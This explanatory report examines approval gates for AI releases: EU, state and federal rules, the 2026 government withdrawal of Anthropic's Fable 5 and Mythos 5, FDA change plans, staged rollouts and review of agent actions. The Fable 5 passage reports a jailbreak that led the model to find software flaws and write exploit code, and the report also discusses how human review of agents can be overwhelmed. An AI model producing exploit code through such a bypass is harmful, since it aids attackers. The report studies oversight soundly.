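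3. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or withhold or withdraw it.
4. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding, how it made the decision, and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The last step produces an unusually good record of the developer's reasons. For example, a developer might write that its safeguards are sufficient as long as nobody can copy the model. If someone later steals the model, the AI Office can point to the developer's own account of why the approval has lapsed. But the public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing.

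The developer still chooses the criteria and decides whether it has met them, and it doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Office can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, and order the developer to restrict or recall it. The Code therefore makes the developer accountable to the Office, which can impose serious consequences, but usually only after the model is on the market.

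### Three state laws without a veto

American states have not gone as far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

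With each new model, these companies publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

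SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its stopping rule in February 2026. The fine is also small for large developers. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million.

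New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company ignored its own framework, which outsiders can rarely establish from published reports. But OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.6 and its release of GPT-6 Astra came about two months apart, so a company may make several release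 decisions before an annual audit finds a problem.

None of the three laws lets a state official stop a release. They require companies to explain their decisions, but companies can still make bad ones. The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that came closer to imposing a gate. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act in 2025, then dropped it in amendments negotiated with the governor.

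### Rules for governments' own AI

Governments have imposed stricter gates on their own use of AI. In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It would normally cover a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, leading an agency to stop the payments.

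Before using the system, the agency has to test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, monitor its results, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they have to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements.

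This covers nearly all of the eight duties, but it has exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if complying would seriously obstruct an important operation, and small pilots can be exempt. A waiver is better than quiet non-compliance because it leaves a record of who decided what. The reviewer also works for the agency, which may be eager to launch the system.

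Canada requires more senior approval for riskier systems. Under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. The department's most senior civil servant must approve the operation of a system at level three, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve it at level four. At both levels, a person must make the final decision in individual cases. Departments also publish their assessments and tell people how to challenge a decision.

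This resembles the US military's rule that a higher risk needs a more senior signature, and it has the same weakness. The department itself answers the questionnaire that determines who has to sign, so an optimistic answer can keep the decision within the department. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can compare them with what the system does.

### Washington withdraws two models

In 2026, the US government began to intervene directly in private companies' AI model releases. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release.

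The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

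A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

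According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

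*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' disagreement about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and already known, and thought other public models could find them too. It later tested this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. The test doesn't show whether the jailbreak could have unlocked something worse.

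In private negotiations, officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to people who described the talks in Fortune (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day.

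Meanwhile, OpenAI had changed its plans for GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on June 26 it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a CNBC report, described officials deciding which organisations could use new frontier models early, which the companies had previously decided themselves.

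### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, even if no single step creates one. Officials choose the standard, decide who gets early access, and influence when the public can use a model. After what happened to Anthropic, any company would hesitate to decline a voluntary request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold.

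The administration rejects this description. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. That is hard to reconcile with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick also wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

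For those 18 days, Anthropic literally needed a licence. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI didn't need one but complied with a request from a government that had just shown what it could do to a rival. "De facto licensing" fairly describes that pressure, but it's less certain how far the system extends, because nobody outside it has seen the rules.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get an export licence, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials often use such letters for chip exports to China and don't publish them, but that applying one to all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented. It isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as exporting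 it. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The withdrawal did worst on the duty to record reasons. Secrecy can be justified, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but the government could still have described the kind of harm it feared and what Anthropic had to do to end the ban, or at least explained both privately in its letter. Without a stated criterion, nobody can check whether the new classifier resolved the concern, whether Anthropic simply made enough concessions, or whether the concern was sound.

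The same gap raised suspicions about the government's motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the company was fighting that decision in court. The government may have acted purely for security reasons, but it left no public record that could show this.

The voluntary framework has the same problem. Officials finished it in time for an August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The people this gate is supposed to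 protect therefore don't know the criteria for passing it, although developers may.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's state-held gate is much more orderly. A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers, also in separate stages for cars with and without drivers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the commission, lists four CPUC approvals between July 2019 and August 2023.

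A permit covers a defined set of conditions, known as the operational design domain. Waymo's covers freeways and city streets at all speed limits and all hours, including in rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. A company can't extend the domain on the basis of a good record alone. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new type of vehicle. Waymo then had to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which would take effect only when the commission approved it in writing. Before the change, anyone could file a protest within 20 days, with grounds and supporting facts.

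The DMV can also restrict an existing permit. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, and MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the restriction covered both its deployment and its driverless-testing permits.

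The DMV banned Waymo from California freeways because it found an "imminent hazard to public safety" in the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and said it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It also suspended freeway rides elsewhere, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

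Waymo's good safety record doesn't undermine the DMV's decision. The company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it provides little evidence about safety there. Several incursions without a crash are weak statistical evidence of danger, but construction crews work on foot near fast traffic, and a regulator shouldn't have to wait for a car to hit a worker before acting.

The table compares the California restriction with the federal withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

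| Duty | Federal withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | California's freeway restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Partly; Lutnick signed the letter that ended it | Partly; the DMV answers for it as an agency |
| Recorded reasons | No specific reasons in the letter, which remains unpublished | A public finding that describes the incidents |
| Traceability | Two named models, but no published test or criterion | Dated permits for specified vehicles, roads and conditions |
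| Independent challenge | Amazon's researchers found the problem; CAISI tested the safeguards | State regulators separate from the company |
| Proportion to risk | All foreign nationals, and so in practice every user | Freeways only; city service continued |
| Authority to stop | Yes, with immediate effect | Yes, with immediate effect |
| Continuing duty | Later commitments by Anthropic to share information | A permit that the DMV can restrict after incidents |
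| Redress for those affected | No published route for users | Protests to the CPUC before some changes, but no compensation |

California could restrict one kind of road because the permit already described where the cars may drive. A permit for a general-purpose model would need comparable limits, such as separate permission for advanced hacking abilities, long unsupervised tasks and use inside the developer's own research. Software can enforce these limits, though less reliably than a map can keep a car off a freeway. Waymo also had years to pass through the state's stages, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

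### Who should hold the gate?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a serious case for leaving the decision with companies. It argues that AI changes too fast for legislators to set detailed rules now without risking bad ones. The companies have much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and requires evidence that government can check. The results can then inform stricter laws. But a check may find that a company has accepted far too much risk. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but a reckless decision may be legal if the framework allows it.

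An industry standards body could set a minimum for all companies. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test models before deployment. Such a body could hire specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests within weeks. Like OpenAI's proposed limits, it would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

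But the companies would pay for the body and probably write many of its rules. American law effectively requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules. A voluntary club would lack both protections, so a developer that disliked a test result could leave, and the remaining members would have a reason to make the tests easier.

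Independent evaluators would have less of a stake in the result. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for evaluators to have "employee-like access". Such access would give them the contact with the company that the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case lacked. Embedded evaluators could also object before training, when changes are easier to make.

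Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit group, told Rubio-Licht that such evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Someone has to set measurement standards, report failed checks to people outside the company and make it fix the problems. Otherwise, the evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise". An embedded examiner might also grow close to the staff, or depend on the company for the next contract.

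Elon Musk has suggested that rivals test each other's models, which would solve the problem of examiners being too friendly with developers. But a competitor can gain from an alarming result. The Amazon report helped take Fable 5 off the market, so an examiner's findings would need independent confirmation before they could block a release.

Mandatory government testing is the strongest option, and a growing number of companies support some version of it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for it before the release of "frontier-defining" models, alongside tests by the developer and qualified third parties. Government testers may have classified information about weapons or attackers that no company can see, and a law would bind companies that would not join voluntarily. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order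 already contains the basic structure and should have made it compulsory. Anthropic objected to its treatment but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set out in law.

The main objection is political. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any choke point will become a tool of whichever administration inherits it, and prefers voluntary testing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has a similar fear, and imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. There is already reason to worry about the testers' independence. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI's renamed successor, supposedly an independent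 division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These fears are a good argument against a gate that depends on one official's discretion, but a weaker one against a law that requires published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with protections of this kind. A licensing law would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publication.

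Congress would also have to decide what happens if the testers haven't reached a conclusion by their deadline, say after 30 days. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous one through without anyone accepting the risk. If the company has to wait, officials could block a release indefinitely by doing nothing, and would never have to defend a refusal. A better rule would require a named official to approve the model, refuse it or extend the deadline once, with written reasons that a court could review.

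## How can gates govern a system that keeps changing?

A gatekeeper approves one version of an AI system for one use in one setting, but the system rarely stays the same for long. Developers retrain it, replace the model inside it and connect it to new tools, and users find new uses for it.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. Little of the original assessment would apply to the new system. Smaller changes are harder to judge, such as using the software for all vacancies, retraining it on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off on a settings screen. Lowering the cut-off changes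 who gets an interview without changing the code.

Reviewing every change at the gate would overwhelm the reviewers, but if no change ever requires a new review, the original approval soon becomes meaningless. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which changes require another gate review.

### Changes that reopen a gate

A change trigger is a preset condition that ends an approval and sends the system back to the gate. The EU AI Act's main trigger is a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. This is a change that the provider (usually the developer) did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Recital 128 of the Act, a new operating system or software architecture could qualify.

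Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same user. That text predates the Digital Omnibus, which amended the article. The new assessment can be narrower than the original, because the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets a company skip retesting anything the change doesn't affect.

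Under the Act, if the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified software and has to assess it. The vendor must help by supplying information and technical access, but Schnurr finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification.

Providers have considerable control over when they need a new assessment, because a change they planned for doesn't trigger one. A vendor could assess its hiring software for every kind of retail job at the start and extend it to more of those jobs later without a new assessment. That is reasonable if the vendor tested the software for all those jobs. But vendors of hiring software carry out their own assessments, so no outsider checks whether they did this testing before the software goes on sale.

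Small updates can also add up. Suppose the sepsis alert from the earlier example finds 86% of cases when the hospital approves it, and the hospital reviews only updates that lower this figure by more than 1 percentage point. Six updates that each lose 0.4 points would lower it to 83.6%, below the hospital's minimum of 85%, without triggering a review. If the hospital compared each update with the approved version rather than with the previous update, the third one would trigger a review. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a similar periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that it would add to the cost of compliance.

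A system can get worse even if nobody has altered it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that score to adjust how readily it warns staff after the operation. The vendor of the scoring program recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the warning program now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and may miss deteriorating patients. Neither vendor is well placed to notice. The hospital connected the two programs, so it needs its own trigger for changes in any system that feeds another.

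General-purpose assistants have no approved purpose to compare a new use with. A company might license one for all its staff, and people in human resources might start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. Nobody has modified the software or decided to buy a hiring tool, and Schnurr considers it unclear when the Act's stricter rules would apply. *Article 96* requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. Meanwhile, the company could adopt a simpler trigger and require approval before the assistant's output influences any decision about a person's job.

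### Changes approved in advance

A trigger that is too broad can discourage useful repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes at the same time as the device itself by submitting a predetermined change control plan. These plans are optional, and Congress authorized them in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

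The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of each change that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the performance they must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

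The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains how to use an approved plan. The manufacturer first checks that the plan describes the change, then that the manufacturer has followed the protocol's methods and met its performance criteria. If so, it can introduce the change without a new submission, and it keeps a record of its analysis. If not, it must determine whether the ordinary rules require a new submission. They usually do, because a plan should cover only changes significant enough to require a submission.

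Suppose a vendor has a plan to retrain the sepsis alert every three months on records of the same kind. Each new version has to find at least 85% of cases, with a gap of at most 5 points between patient groups. The vendor can immediately release a version that finds 88% with a gap of 4 points. It can't use the plan to release a version that finds 90% with a gap of 6 points. It also can't use the plan to add bedside video as an input, because the FDA never reviewed that change.

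The FDA still decides, but earlier, and it accepts a range of future versions that it can't yet examine. It therefore relies heavily on the protocol. If the vendor tests every version on the same old records, for example, it may gradually tune the model to those records while performance on new patients gets worse.

Two rules limit how far devices can drift. First, a plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan must file a new submission and establish the plan again. Second, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, as is possible for some devices, it must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes under its plan. Otherwise, each new product could build on the accumulated changes in the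 last one.

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The FDA reviews an American manufacturer's plan, but a European vendor of hiring software would set its own limits and judge whether it had kept to them.

### Shadow running and gradual rollout

Good limits still depend on predicting how a new version will behave. In shadow running, like the silent trial on the hospital's general wards, the team can compare a new version with the old one on thousands of live cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But the team can't learn this way whether nurses would have ignored the new alerts, or how a chatbot conversation would have continued after a different reply.

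In a gradual rollout, the team starts with a few users and widens access in steps. The team sets how long each step lasts and which result would stop it.

Suppose a service has 200,000 daily users, and an update has a fault that harms 1 user in 10,000 each day. For the table, also suppose that every user faces the same independent risk each day and that the team learns of every harm.

| Share of users | Users per day | Expected harms per day | Chance of at least one harm on the first day | Time needed for a 95% chance of at least one harm |
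|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 15 days |
| 10% | 20,000 | 2 | 86% | 1.5 days |
| 100% | 200,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% | Under 4 hours |

The times follow from the rule of three. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault this rare, the team needs about 30,000 user-days (one user for one day), which takes 15 days with 2,000 users. A one-day step at 1% would probably catch a fault that harms 1 user in 100, because the fault would harm about 20 people. But the step has an 82% chance of missing the rarer fault.

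At any of the three steps, about three people will be harmed, on average, in the time it takes to reach that 95% chance. A small step helps by limiting the harm while the team reacts. If the team needs three days to confirm the cause of a complaint and withdraw the update, the expected number of people harmed in those days is 0.6 at 1%, 6 at 10% and 60 at full release.

Faults are harder to detect in practice. If users report only one harm in five, the 15 days become 75. The old version may also cause some of the same harm, so a single complaint is weak evidence of a new fault. Suppose the old version harms 1 user in 20,000 each day. Over 200,000 user-days, the team would expect 10 harms if the new version is no worse than the old one and 20 if it is faulty. If the team stops the rollout at 16 harms, it has about a 5% chance of stopping a version that is no worse and an 84% chance of stopping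 the faulty one. Collecting this evidence takes 100 days with 1% of users, 10 days with 10% and one day at full release.

A sensible plan might therefore be a day or two at 1%, to catch gross failures, followed by ten days at 10%. This is acceptable only if the harm is fairly minor. If the fault could kill someone, the team needs much stronger evidence before the rollout starts, because it would otherwise be relying on deaths to reveal the fault.

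If the fault affects only people with an unusual trait, such as a rare type of phone, watching the same 2,000 users for months won't help much. If 1 person in 10,000 has the trait, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 users has it. The team would have to keep bringing in new users to find the fault.

The first users of a new version take a risk on behalf of everyone else, often without knowing it. Schnurr discusses A/B tests, which send randomly chosen users to a new version, and private previews for selected customers. The EU AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so it isn't clear when an A/B test or preview counts as a release. High-risk systems have a separate route for real-world tests, which requires a written plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent.

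### Automated gates

Teams that release updates every day can't hold a meeting about each one. Many instead build gates into the software that assembles and releases new versions. In Catapang's design, the gate compares test results with thresholds and can block a release or "throttle" it, perhaps by limiting how many requests the new version handles. The gate also keeps a signed record of each decision.

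Such a record can prove that the software followed its rule, but a person has to justify the rule itself, so accountability rests with whoever set the threshold and whoever lets a blocked release through. An engineer who lowers a threshold from 85% to 80% in a settings file achieves the same thing as a manager who grants an exception, but may attract much less attention. Threshold changes should therefore pass a gate too, with a named approver and a written reason. Exceptions should also have an expiry date.

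*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes how a global bank controlled changes to AI used in lending. A committee recorded each system's risk tier, the checks required for that tier, and who could approve model changes and under what conditions. The bank then built these requirements into its credit-approval process. Relationship managers, who deal with clients, could not skip the checks, and any exception needed signatures from both the business and risk sides.

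Requiring both signatures makes it harder to approve an exception quietly, because someone outside the business side has to agree. The study relies mainly on interviews with senior staff and practitioners at seven organisations, so it is better evidence of how the bank designed its controls than of how often people bypassed them.

### How many actions can people review?

With AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, people need some control over individual actions as well as over new versions. An agent may change files, send messages and move data thousands of times a day, and the people who approved its release can't have considered every case.

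*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate built for such actions. The agent proposes an action, and separate software with fixed rules allows it, denies it or sends it to a person for review. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it, and unfamiliar actions go to review. For example, an agent might ask to install a program on a company's live systems and supply an approved change ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the installation. The gate still sends the request to a person, because complete paperwork doesn't show that anyone accountable has accepted the action.

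The researchers tested the gate on 150 invented cases. Two people independently judged every case and agreed on all of them, allowing 80, sending 20 to review and denying 50. The gate allowed nothing that they would have stopped. But it sent 50 cases to review, and 30 of those were among the 80 they had allowed. A real company would have a different mix of cases, so its share of needless reviews could be higher or lower.

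Needless reviews use up time that reviewers need for dangerous actions. Suppose two reviewers each work seven hours a day and need four minutes per action. They can check 210 actions a day (2 × 420 ÷ 4). If the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, the gate can send the reviewers only about 2% of them. If it sends 5%, or 500 actions, the reviewers must either spend less than two minutes on each or let 290 pile up every day. They may well start approving requests without really reading them.

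Nasdaq has this problem on a larger scale. Its AI system for detecting market manipulation can generate hundreds of high-risk alerts per second, and Lanzolla and colleagues report that surges can overwhelm investigators. Investigators record why they judged each alert real or false, and developers use those judgements to adjust the thresholds and reduce false alarms.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but a company can usually add agents faster than staff. It would do better to reserve individual approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or paying a supplier. It could approve whole classes of routine actions in advance, with limits on their size and frequency, much as the FDA approves a change plan, and have reviewers check a random sample afterwards. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also describe testing new rules in shadow mode and listing which actions the rules would newly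 allow, send for review or deny. A company could then estimate the extra review work before switching the rules on.

When the review queue is full, the agent should wait. If it may go ahead whenever reviewers don't answer in time, people will have the least control on the busiest days.

### The agile objection

In agile development, teams release small changes often and revise their plans as they learn from users. Supporters of agile development object that gates are slow and depend on stable requirements. A team that fixes its acceptance criteria in January may discover in March that users need something else. If gatekeepers meet once a month, a team that could release every week may bundle four weeks of changes, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a fault. Delay can also be dangerous when the update waiting for approval fixes a security flaw.

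Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, replied that Stage-Gate is neither linear nor rigid, though he accepted that companies can make it too bureaucratic. He described leaner gates, overlapping stages, and versions of the process scaled to project size. He also recommended "spiral" development, in which a team repeatedly builds something, shows it to customers and revises it. He added that project teams could manage some gates themselves, and that a rigorous review after launch would improve accountability.

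These versions largely answer the complaint about speed. They also let requirements change between gates, although a team that changes its criteria after seeing bad results still has to justify that to someone else. Self-managed gates are more of a problem because a team that approves its own work has no separate forum. The gate may be a useful habit, but it doesn't make the team accountable in Bovens's sense. Self-approval is probably fine for a change that the team can undo in minutes and that stays within limits someone else has approved. A change that gives the system new tools, a new group of users or control over irreversible actions needs a gatekeeper from outside the team.

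### Reversing a release

Frequent releases are much safer if the team can reverse them, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. A reversal needs a trigger, an owner, a tested rollback (a return to the earlier version) and notice to users.

The trigger should be a number or event that the team chose before the release, such as the 16 harms in the rollout example, so that nobody has to negotiate it while people are getting hurt. The owner should be a named person who is on duty and can act without calling a meeting. In Catapang's example, a newly trained model produces too much toxic text. The software blocks it and restores the last version that passed, and the safety lead must approve the repair and the new tests.

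The team should practise the rollback, because restoring the old model may not be enough. The old version may be unable to read data the new one saved, or may bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. Other systems may have adapted to the new version, so the hospital with linked programs would have to recheck its warning program after restoring the old risk scores. A rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment.

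Users need notice because they may have acted on faulty output. If a new version of the sepsis alert missed cases for a week, the hospital would have to find the patients that version had assessed, which it could do only if its logs recorded the version used for each patient.

A developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because its customers had no copy of the weights. The developer of a downloadable model can remove the file and publish a corrected version, but can't make people delete the old one, and a regulator's recall order wouldn't remove every copy either. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. The developer can offer the model on its own servers first and widen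 access gradually, but no later gate can undo the publication of the weights. Whoever approves publication therefore has to consider what people could do with the model for years afterwards.

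## Do gates change decisions, and how do they fail?

Gates take up staff time and delay releases, so an organisation needs reason to think they improve decisions. Most of the favourable evidence comes from ordinary product development. The evidence on AI includes some counts of review committees' decisions and several assessments of companies' written policies. In two well-documented failures, one in spaceflight and one in AI, people raised the right doubts before the decision, but the launch went ahead anyway.

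### Gates and commercial success

*Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) compared how 211 businesses develop new products. Cooper and Edgett sent a long questionnaire to members of a benchmarking association and to the mailing list of their own firm, the Product Development Institute. Half of the businesses in the final sample had annual sales of $1 billion or more.

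Respondents rated their own business from 0 to 10 on three measures: profit from new products relative to research spending, sales against target, and profit against target. The best performers scored at least 7 on two of these and at least 4 on the third. The worst performers scored 3 or less on at least two.

| Practice | Best performers | Worst performers |
|---|---|---|
| A clear, defined development process | 90% | 44% |
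| Staff really use the process | 60% | 19% |
| The process helps teams get what they need | 70% | 23% |
| Written go/kill criteria for each gate | 85% | About 25% |
| Objective decisions based on facts | Just over half | 15% |

In about half of the businesses, gate meetings tended to end without a decision and served as project updates. Only 37% said that their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions.

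The survey is good evidence that successful companies run their gates differently, but much weaker evidence that the gates made them successful. A company with capable managers and plenty of money may have both good gates and good products. The same people rated the results and described the process, and someone whose products are selling well may remember the meetings more favorably. This bias is less of a problem for reports of whether written criteria existed than for reports of whether decisions were "objective".

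The groups were also small. The published percentages are consistent with 20 best performers and 27 worst performers out of 155 businesses, which suggests that many of the 211 didn't answer every question. In a group of 20, one different answer changes the result by 5 percentage points.

Cooper and Edgett have a commercial interest in the answer, since both work for the Product Development Institute, which owns the Stage-Gate trademark. Even so, Cooper (2006), in *Winning at new products*, had concluded from an earlier survey that a great process is "not a standalone driver" of performance. Neither survey measured safety, so the invented product described earlier, which earned its maker money while doing more damage to strangers, would have counted as a success in both.

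### What AI reviews have stopped or changed

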